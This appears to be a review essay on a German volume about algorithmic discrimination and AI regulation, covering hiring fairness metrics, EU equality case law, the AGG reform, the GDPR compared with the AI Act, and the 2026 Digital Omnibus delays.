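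Under section 22 of the AGG, a rejected applicant must fully prove less favourable treatment but needs only circumstantial evidence that a protected attribute caused it. The employer then has to disprove discrimination. An applicant cannot show how a model treats other people without the employer's data. The authors therefore propose that applicants should only have to prove the rejection itself and produce some evidence of a link to the protected attribute.

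Even this may not reveal the training data. If an outside developer holds the data, the employer can formally notify the developer of the lawsuit, which makes it harder for the developer to dispute the judgment later. But the developer may prefer to pay the employer's losses and keep the data secret. Civil lawsuits therefore cannot ensure that systems are fair, and the authors call for strong public audits.

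### Using protected attributes to make a system fairer

A developer who wants to avoid direct discrimination normally leaves sex and ethnic origin out of the model. Computer scientists call this fairness by unawareness. In the eighth chapter, Hoffmann, Vogt, Hauer and Zweig examine whether the law should require it. They also published an English article with the same title, *Fairness by awareness?* (2022), in *Computer Law and Security Review*.

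The chapter tests a scenario against the AGG's ban on disadvantage. It interprets the ban by its wording, its place in the Act, its purpose and its history, and then in light of the EU directives and the EU Charter. It considers separately whether an employer could justify a distinction in the scenario and in reality, then criticises the present law.

A related paper, *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification* (Amir Haeri and Zweig, 2020), shows why computer scientists object to unawareness, though the chapter may use a different example. The paper describes a hiring system that receives only applicants' university grades and years of experience. Among the suitable candidates, the women have better grades and the men more experience. Most of the data come from men, so a single model learns to select for experience. It classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64%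 of the women. If the system instead uses the applicant's sex to choose between separate models for men and women, it classifies everyone correctly.

The perfect score is due to the way the example was drawn, since real applicants do not separate so neatly. But the mechanism is realistic, and Amir Haeri and Zweig also found on real data sets that removing protected attributes can make a system less fair. They propose two statistical tests before training, to check whether the groups' data have different distributions and whether one group is harder to classify. They conclude that whether to remove protected attributes depends on the data, and that lawmakers should not apply a rule made for humans to machines, because researchers can examine the fairness of an algorithm's decisions separately from its inputs.

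If a man and a woman both have excellent grades and two years' experience, the separate models may accept the woman and reject the man, although they differ only in sex. This meets the AGG's definition of direct discrimination almost word for word, even if each prediction is correct. Section 5 might justify the method as a measure against existing disadvantages, but the man could reply that his rejection serves accuracy rather than equality.

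Poe (2023) takes a much stricter view in *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law*, arguing that many supposedly fair systems discriminate unlawfully because they equalise results between groups that are not equally qualified. Poe bases this argument on four judgments of the Court of Justice about measures in favour of women.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court held it unlawful for the city of Bremen to give a woman automatic priority over an equally qualified man for a post in its parks department. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted priority for equally qualified women if the employer assesses each candidate individually and can choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed employers to guarantee interviews to women who meet all the requirements, and in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it forbade them to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a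 better-qualified man.

In the earlier example, the tool would have to add twelve women to select 50 instead of 38. It has rejected only six qualified women, so at least six of the twelve would be unqualified according to the record, while ten qualified men would still be rejected. An employer could perhaps invite the six qualified women to interviews under *Badeck*. Adding the other six to equalise the numbers looks much more like *Abrahamsson*. In a later paper, *The Conflict Between Algorithmic Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Poe and El Mestari (2024) compare adjusting a system to satisfy independence with using a quota.

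Poe's view of independence largely matches that of the seventh chapter's English paper. But Poe's title is broader than the argument supports. The argument applies to systems that disregard differences in qualification, and separation takes account of them. It also treats the recorded differences as real. If 20 qualified women have been recorded as unqualified, a developer who corrects for this is repairing a measurement, not giving anyone preference. The Court acknowledged in *Marschall* that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have the same chances. But it is difficult to prove how large the error is, and simply forcing equal results does not prove it.

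*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* distinguishes people who think it is wrong in itself to base decisions on group membership from those who favour algorithms that ignore it because they expect fairer outcomes. Amir Haeri and Zweig's evidence can persuade only the second group. The ban on direct discrimination is closer to the first view, since good results are not normally a defence.

Höltgen and Oliver show that even the evidence on outcomes is mixed. They accept that leaving out a protected attribute does not by itself guarantee fairness, because other data can reveal a person's group. But they find, in theory and on several data sets, that it can narrow the gap in selection rates with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the reason is that a cut-off can magnify a small difference. If a model gave every man a 55% chance of success and every woman 45%, a cut-off of 50% would select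 all the men and none of the women. Models that select different people can also be almost equally accurate overall, which gives the developer a choice.

Höltgen and Oliver's practical case is an Austrian model that used gender as an input for assigning unemployed people to job training. Officials defended the model by saying its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver show that a model without gender would have performed equally well and been fairer.

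This does not refute Amir Haeri and Zweig, because they measured whether a system is equally accurate for both groups, while Höltgen and Oliver measured whether it selects both at similar rates. In both papers, the effect varied with the data. The safest conclusion is that developers should test models with and without the attribute, but using it to decide about individual applicants needs a legal basis that the AGG does not clearly provide.

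### Data for detecting bias and the reform of the AGG

Testing an algorithm for discrimination requires data on the protected attribute, even if the finished model doesn't use it. The GDPR makes this difficult for ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation because it gives such data special protection. Data on sex and age fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems, which include most recruitment software, to process specially protected data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be insufficient. The provider must also restrict access to the data and their reuse, keep them from others, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period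 has ended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to more systems and to the firms that use them, so a company that wants to rely on it needs to check which version applies.

The exception allows a provider to discover that its tool rejects too many applicants of Turkish origin and to retrain it, but does not permit an employer to give such applicants extra points. Equality law still governs that question, so the dispute over the eighth chapter continues even where the data are available.

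In June 2026, the German government introduced a bill to reform the AGG, the *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2026). It is meant to make protection more effective, strengthen enforcement and remove uncertainties. The Bundestag scheduled the bill's first reading for 11 June, according to Hausding's *Erste Lesung zur Novelle des Allgemeinen Gleichbehandlungsgesetzes* (2026). The bill was still before parliament on 24 June, when the government forwarded its reply to the comments of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. By then Germany had missed the 19 June deadline for two EU directives that the bill implements.

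The ministries' draft of April 2026 would extend the time for making a claim from two months to four, set up a conciliation service at the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and let the agency support claimants in court. These changes would help victims of algorithmic discrimination as much as other victims, but the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte lists protection against algorithmic decisions among the subjects the draft omits. The Anti-Discrimination Agency had commissioned a legal opinion on this subject, Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Towfigh's *The General Equal Treatment Act and the protection against discrimination* (2023). According to its fact sheet, many cases of discrimination by automated decision-making go unnoticed.

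The AGG's general rules can apply to an employer who uses software, so the civil rights group goes too far when it says that the law currently offers no way to act against such discrimination. Its point about enforcement is stronger. It wants manufacturers and users to disclose how their systems work, and recognised associations to be able to sue without an individual victim. The trade union federation DGB (2026) also demands a right to sue for unions and anti-discrimination associations. Such a right would suit these cases particularly well, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while an association with technical expertise could gather enough decisions to show a pattern.

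## How the contributors would regulate AI

Equality law mostly applies after the event, when a rejected applicant sues. Chapters 9 to 12 discuss rules that could apply before a system decides about anyone. In their English paper, Orwat and colleagues justify such rules partly by the difficulty of proving harm afterwards and partly by scale, since a single faulty program applies the same faulty rule to everyone it processes.

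Legislators can take a risk-based approach, which sorts systems by their level of risk and reserves strict duties for the riskiest, or a rights-based approach, which sets rules that apply regardless of risk. For example, a right to have a person review a loan refusal would be rights-based if it covered every lender that used software, and risk-based if it covered only systems on an official high-risk list.

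### Value choices in measuring risk

The tenth chapter discusses both approaches. The English paper by the same authors begins with a difference between AI and older risks that authorities regulate. A toxicologist can measure the dose at which a solvent damages the liver, and an authority can then set a limit for workplaces. Researchers can likewise find out what makes a program discriminate, but not how much discrimination is acceptable. Orwat and colleagues give four examples of what they call "normative ambiguity", where people reasonably disagree about what a right means and therefore about what counts as harming it.

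Human dignity is the most basic right in German constitutional law, which forbids treating a person as a mere object. A program that scores loan applicants by the behaviour of people with similar data comes close to doing so because it ignores how each applicant differs from them. But banks have always reduced people to numbers on forms, and nobody has worked out criteria for when this violates dignity. The authors want the law to define in advance when it forbids automated decision-making, for instance where the operator cannot explain the criteria or where the decision concerns something a person needs for a decent life. They also object that algorithms cannot give reasons. Language models can now write fluent reasons, but these may not be what produced the result, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

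Data protection can mean control over one's own data, or the freedom to develop one's personality without feeling watched. The second meaning supports stricter limits on ADM, since people who cannot tell how a company will use their data may avoid a service or keep an opinion to themselves. Technical measures of privacy capture little of this second meaning. Under k-anonymity, for example, each record in a data set must look the same as at least k − 1 others. A company could meet this condition and still use a model trained on the data to infer a caller's mood.

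Fairness measures conflict with one another, and choosing any of them already assumes that it is acceptable to judge people by group statistics. In a 2018 ruling on automated credit decisions, Finland's non-discrimination tribunal objected both to the use of protected attributes and to assessing an applicant by data about other people. No fairness measure can meet the second objection, but taken literally, that objection would rule out nearly all credit scoring.

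The common good is the vaguest of the four. It covers harms that no individual could easily sue over, such as the loss of solidarity when insurers or health services tailor their terms to each person.

Somebody therefore has to choose which conception of a right to protect, whether to express it in numbers, how to balance it against other interests and how much risk to accept. Choosing a risk-based approach is itself one of these decisions. According to Orwat and colleagues, the Commission considered rules that would apply regardless of risk and found that they would enforce fundamental rights more effectively, but rejected them because of the cost to authorities and companies.

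A loan program shows how an accuracy figure can obscure such a choice. Suppose 500,000 people apply, of whom 400,000 would repay. With a strict cut-off, the program wrongly refuses 20,000 people and wrongly accepts 20,000 who will default. With a looser one, it wrongly refuses 8,000 and wrongly accepts 35,000. The strict cut-off is more accurate, at 92% against 91.4%, but the looser one spares 12,000 creditworthy people a refusal and leads to 15,000 more defaults. Accuracy counts a wrongful refusal and a default as equally bad, and no measurement can show that they are.

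Under the AI Act, this decision falls largely to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. The provider answers any question the standards leave open and, for most high-risk uses, certifies its own system.

Orwat and colleagues consider this illegitimate. A court reviewing an interference with a right asks whether it serves a public interest and whether milder means exist, whereas a company weighs the right against its own profits. Standards bodies are not much better placed to judge. Affected groups often lack the money to take part, courts exercise little oversight, and the engineers who write the standards have little experience interpreting rights. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that technical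 standards might not fully comply with EU law on data protection or discrimination.

Part of this criticism has lost force. In 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest can require free access to them. This makes it easier to criticise standards, but not to influence them. The authors instead want public debate and legislation before anyone assigns the regulatory tasks, but Parliament can do only part of this work. It can decide whether software may refuse social benefits on its own, but it cannot set an error rate for every kind of program. Refusing to quantify errors does not remove the trade-off either, because a bank makes errors whether or not it calculates them. The argument is most convincing for a few central questions, which the draft Act left to terms such as "appropriate".

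The German chapter also has four pages on the precautionary principle, after a longer part on uncertainty in scientific knowledge about risks. Under this principle, familiar from EU environmental and health law, authorities may act against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. The English paper mentions it only in a note, which reports the legal scholar Raphaël Gellert's argument that it would extend regulation to systems below the high-risk level. Authorities drawing up a high-risk list may mistakenly include a harmless system, whose provider then does needless paperwork, or omit a harmful one, which then harms the people it judges. Precaution means preferring the first mistake. The case for it is good where people would hardly notice the harm or could not undo it, but weaker where software would replace worse human decisions, because delay then also does harm.

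### The GDPR as a model

In the eleventh chapter, Haag and Risthaus consider whether the GDPR should guide the regulation of AI. They examine its instruments one by one, including scope, the general prohibition, "legal protection by design", company officers, documentation, supervision and lawsuits. Readers can compare the main ones directly with the final AI Act.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
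| Starting point | Forbids processing personal data unless one of six legal grounds applies | Permits AI unless a specific ban applies, with duties for listed uses |
| Impact assessment | Anyone responsible for data processing that is likely to create a high risk | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Incident reporting | To the authority within 72 hours, and to the people concerned if their risk is high | To the authority, normally within 15 days, for serious incidents with high-risk systems |
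| Supervision | Independent data protection authorities and a European board that can settle their disputes | National market surveillance authorities, and the Commission's AI Office for some models and systems |
| Highest fines for large firms | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

The GDPR is attractive as a model because its basic duties apply whenever personal data is processed, so nobody has to predict which uses will prove dangerous. Its general prohibition on processing without a legal ground is milder than it sounds, because one of the six grounds is the company's own "legitimate interest", which requires no consent. But a company must still be able to name a ground before it starts, whereas most AI systems need no justification under the AI Act.

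The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, also contains a rule made for ADM. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Orwat and colleagues regard it as a set of conditions for such decisions rather than a real prohibition, because it has several exceptions. They also doubt whether its unclear terms protect dignity. The Court of Justice has since strengthened the rule. In 2023 it held that the German credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily. In 2025 it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

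The two impact assessments differ in who must carry them out. Under the AI Act, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers must assess its effects on fundamental rights, but a private employer that buys recruitment software normally has no such duty, even though the Act classes that software as high-risk. The employer will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil rights organisations, argues that this is a poor substitute because most companies concentrate on data security in practice, whereas harm can also come from the automation itself or from data that are not personal.

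The AI Act's rules on incidents cover more kinds of harm than the GDPR's, but the Act does less for the individual. A breach of duties that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident even if no data leaked. The provider must report it to an authority, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the victims. People can complain under the Act, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to an explanation, but unlike the GDPR, the Act gives them no claim for damages. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The Act also does not require companies to appoint an AI officer comparable to the GDPR's data protection officer.

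Legislators took the AI Act's high fines and the idea of an impact assessment from data protection law, and most of the rest, including the CE mark, standards and market surveillance, from product safety law. The product safety approach suits AI built into a lift or a medical device better than it suits a hiring program, where the harm depends heavily on who uses it and how. Copying the GDPR would also have caused problems, because its enforcement against companies operating across borders has been so slow that the EU adopted additional procedural rules in 2025.

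### Democratising AI

In the ninth chapter, Djeffal addresses who should make the value choices. He considers democratising AI both possible and necessary, and discusses it at the technical, social and governance levels. In his account, law can be a reason to democratise AI, a limit on doing so, and a means of shaping the technology.

Djeffal discusses the technical level in terms of design decisions and the principle that people can shape AI. Suppose a city wants software to allocate nursery places. The developers could train a model on past allocations, but this would hide the city's old priorities in the model's parameters and leave the city council nothing to decide. They could instead give siblings, working hours and distance separate weights that the council sets by vote and can change the following year.

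The social level includes understanding AI's effects and shaping AI through how people interpret and use it. Parents would need to know enough about the ranking to object to it. Djeffal also considers AI as customary law, which arises when people follow a practice for a long time and come to regard it as binding. Something similar could happen in the nursery office if staff were free to depart from the ranking but stopped doing so.

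Governance covers framing as well as organisation. If the city treats the software as an IT purchase, the IT department will compare prices, but the council and the parents have an obvious claim to take part if the city treats it as a way of distributing a scarce public good.

German workplaces already have a form of this participation. Employers need the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI. The expert helps answer the common objection that lay people cannot judge technical systems. But the arrangement does not help job applicants, who have no vote in the works council. Participation can also harm a minority if most participants prefer a rule that disadvantages it, so democratic control needs the legal limits that Djeffal's chapter discusses, and rights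 must bind the council as well as the software company.

### Health codes and a face recognition case in China

Lin's chapter on China covers legislation on personal data, the pandemic's health and travel codes, credit scores such as Sesame Credit, and "smart cities". It then presents three cases. In the first, the traffic police in Changsha cancelled 119 duplicate records of violations on their own initiative. The second concerns a leak of COVID-19 patients' data. The third is Guo Bing's lawsuit against a safari park in Hangzhou, which became known as "the first case of face recognition".

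Guo, a law lecturer, bought an annual pass in 2019 for 1,360 yuan. The contract let him enter by fingerprint. Some months later the park told pass holders that they had to register their faces to enter. Guo refused and sued. In November 2020 the district court held that the park could not change the contract on its own. It awarded Guo 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data, including a photograph. In April 2021 the appeal court ordered the park to delete his fingerprints too, because it had stopped using fingerprint gates and no longer needed the prints.

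Guo won, but neither court stopped the park from scanning other visitors' faces. This illustrates the weakness Orwat and colleagues see in leaving value choices to the courts: somebody has to sue, and the ruling may not apply beyond the case. Since June 2025, Chinese regulations have barred operators from making face recognition the only way to verify people's identity if another method serves the same purpose. This general rule is rights-based in the sense used here because it applies to zoos and banks alike.

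The health codes gave each phone user a colour that determined where they could go. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank customers red, apparently to stop them protesting about frozen savings. The software worked as designed, so a risk assessment of its accuracy would have missed the problem, which was the power of the people who controlled it. Lin concludes by calling for a reasonable legal framework and stronger risk prevention, and the Zhengzhou case suggests that such a framework has to bind officials too.

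### The AI Act in late 2026

The EU chose the risk-based approach. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. It imposes strict duties on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams and credit scoring, and mainly transparency duties on systems such as chatbots. It leaves other systems almost unregulated. The bans come closest to rights-based rules, because testing and documentation cannot make a banned practice lawful. The 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but the final Act has one.

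Providers partly decide which systems count as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though it belongs to a listed field. In 2025 the Commission proposed ending the duty to register these systems in a public database. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but removed the provider's reasons from the public entry, a change EDRi criticises. Authorities can still request the assessment. Journalists and researchers can see that a company exempted itself but not why, so it is hard for them to challenge the value judgment behind the exemption.

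This change was part of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, mainly by delaying it. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation keeps the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 but postpones it too. When it applies, users will be able to refer to their data protection assessment for the parts that overlap. EDRi fears that some will do only the data protection assessment.

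A system on the market before the deadline is exempt from the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Firms therefore don't have to recertify old products, but they also have an incentive to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

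One official reason for the delay was the lack of standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the two standards bodies responsible missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Orwat and colleagues had warned in 2022 that standards might regulate procedures and leave the acceptable level of risk to companies. The published standard does concern procedure, and it doesn't set how many creditworthy people a bank's program may refuse, but one standard is too few to prove them right.

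The Omnibus has critics on both sides. EDRi and its partners see it as a retreat from protections that had not yet begun to apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus's changes are largely cosmetic and only buy time. Both criticisms can be partly right. The Omnibus kept most of the high-risk duties but delayed them, so companies will face nearly the same burden later, and people who apply for jobs or loans will go without the protection for another 16 months.

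Some of its changes go beyond delay. The wider exception for using sensitive data to detect bias, which the Commission had proposed as Article 4a, is now law. AI in machinery has moved out of the Act's general high-risk regime and into machinery law, for which the Commission must adopt equivalent requirements by August 2028. Orwat and colleagues had argued for sensitivity to context, since fairness can mean different things in different fields. But special rules for a sector help only if they cover the rights at stake there, and EDRi points out that machinery law deals with safety and was not designed to address bias or the monitoring of workers.

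According to EDRi, the German government pressed for the machinery exception. It also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its supervisory authorities. Its bill of early 2026 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, although the German data protection authorities had proposed themselves in 2024. The choice fits the Act's origins in product safety and gives companies one main contact, but it puts questions of discrimination and dignity before an agency with little experience of either. Under the amended Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights must request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority rather than directly under the Act, so their access will depend on how quickly that authority responds.
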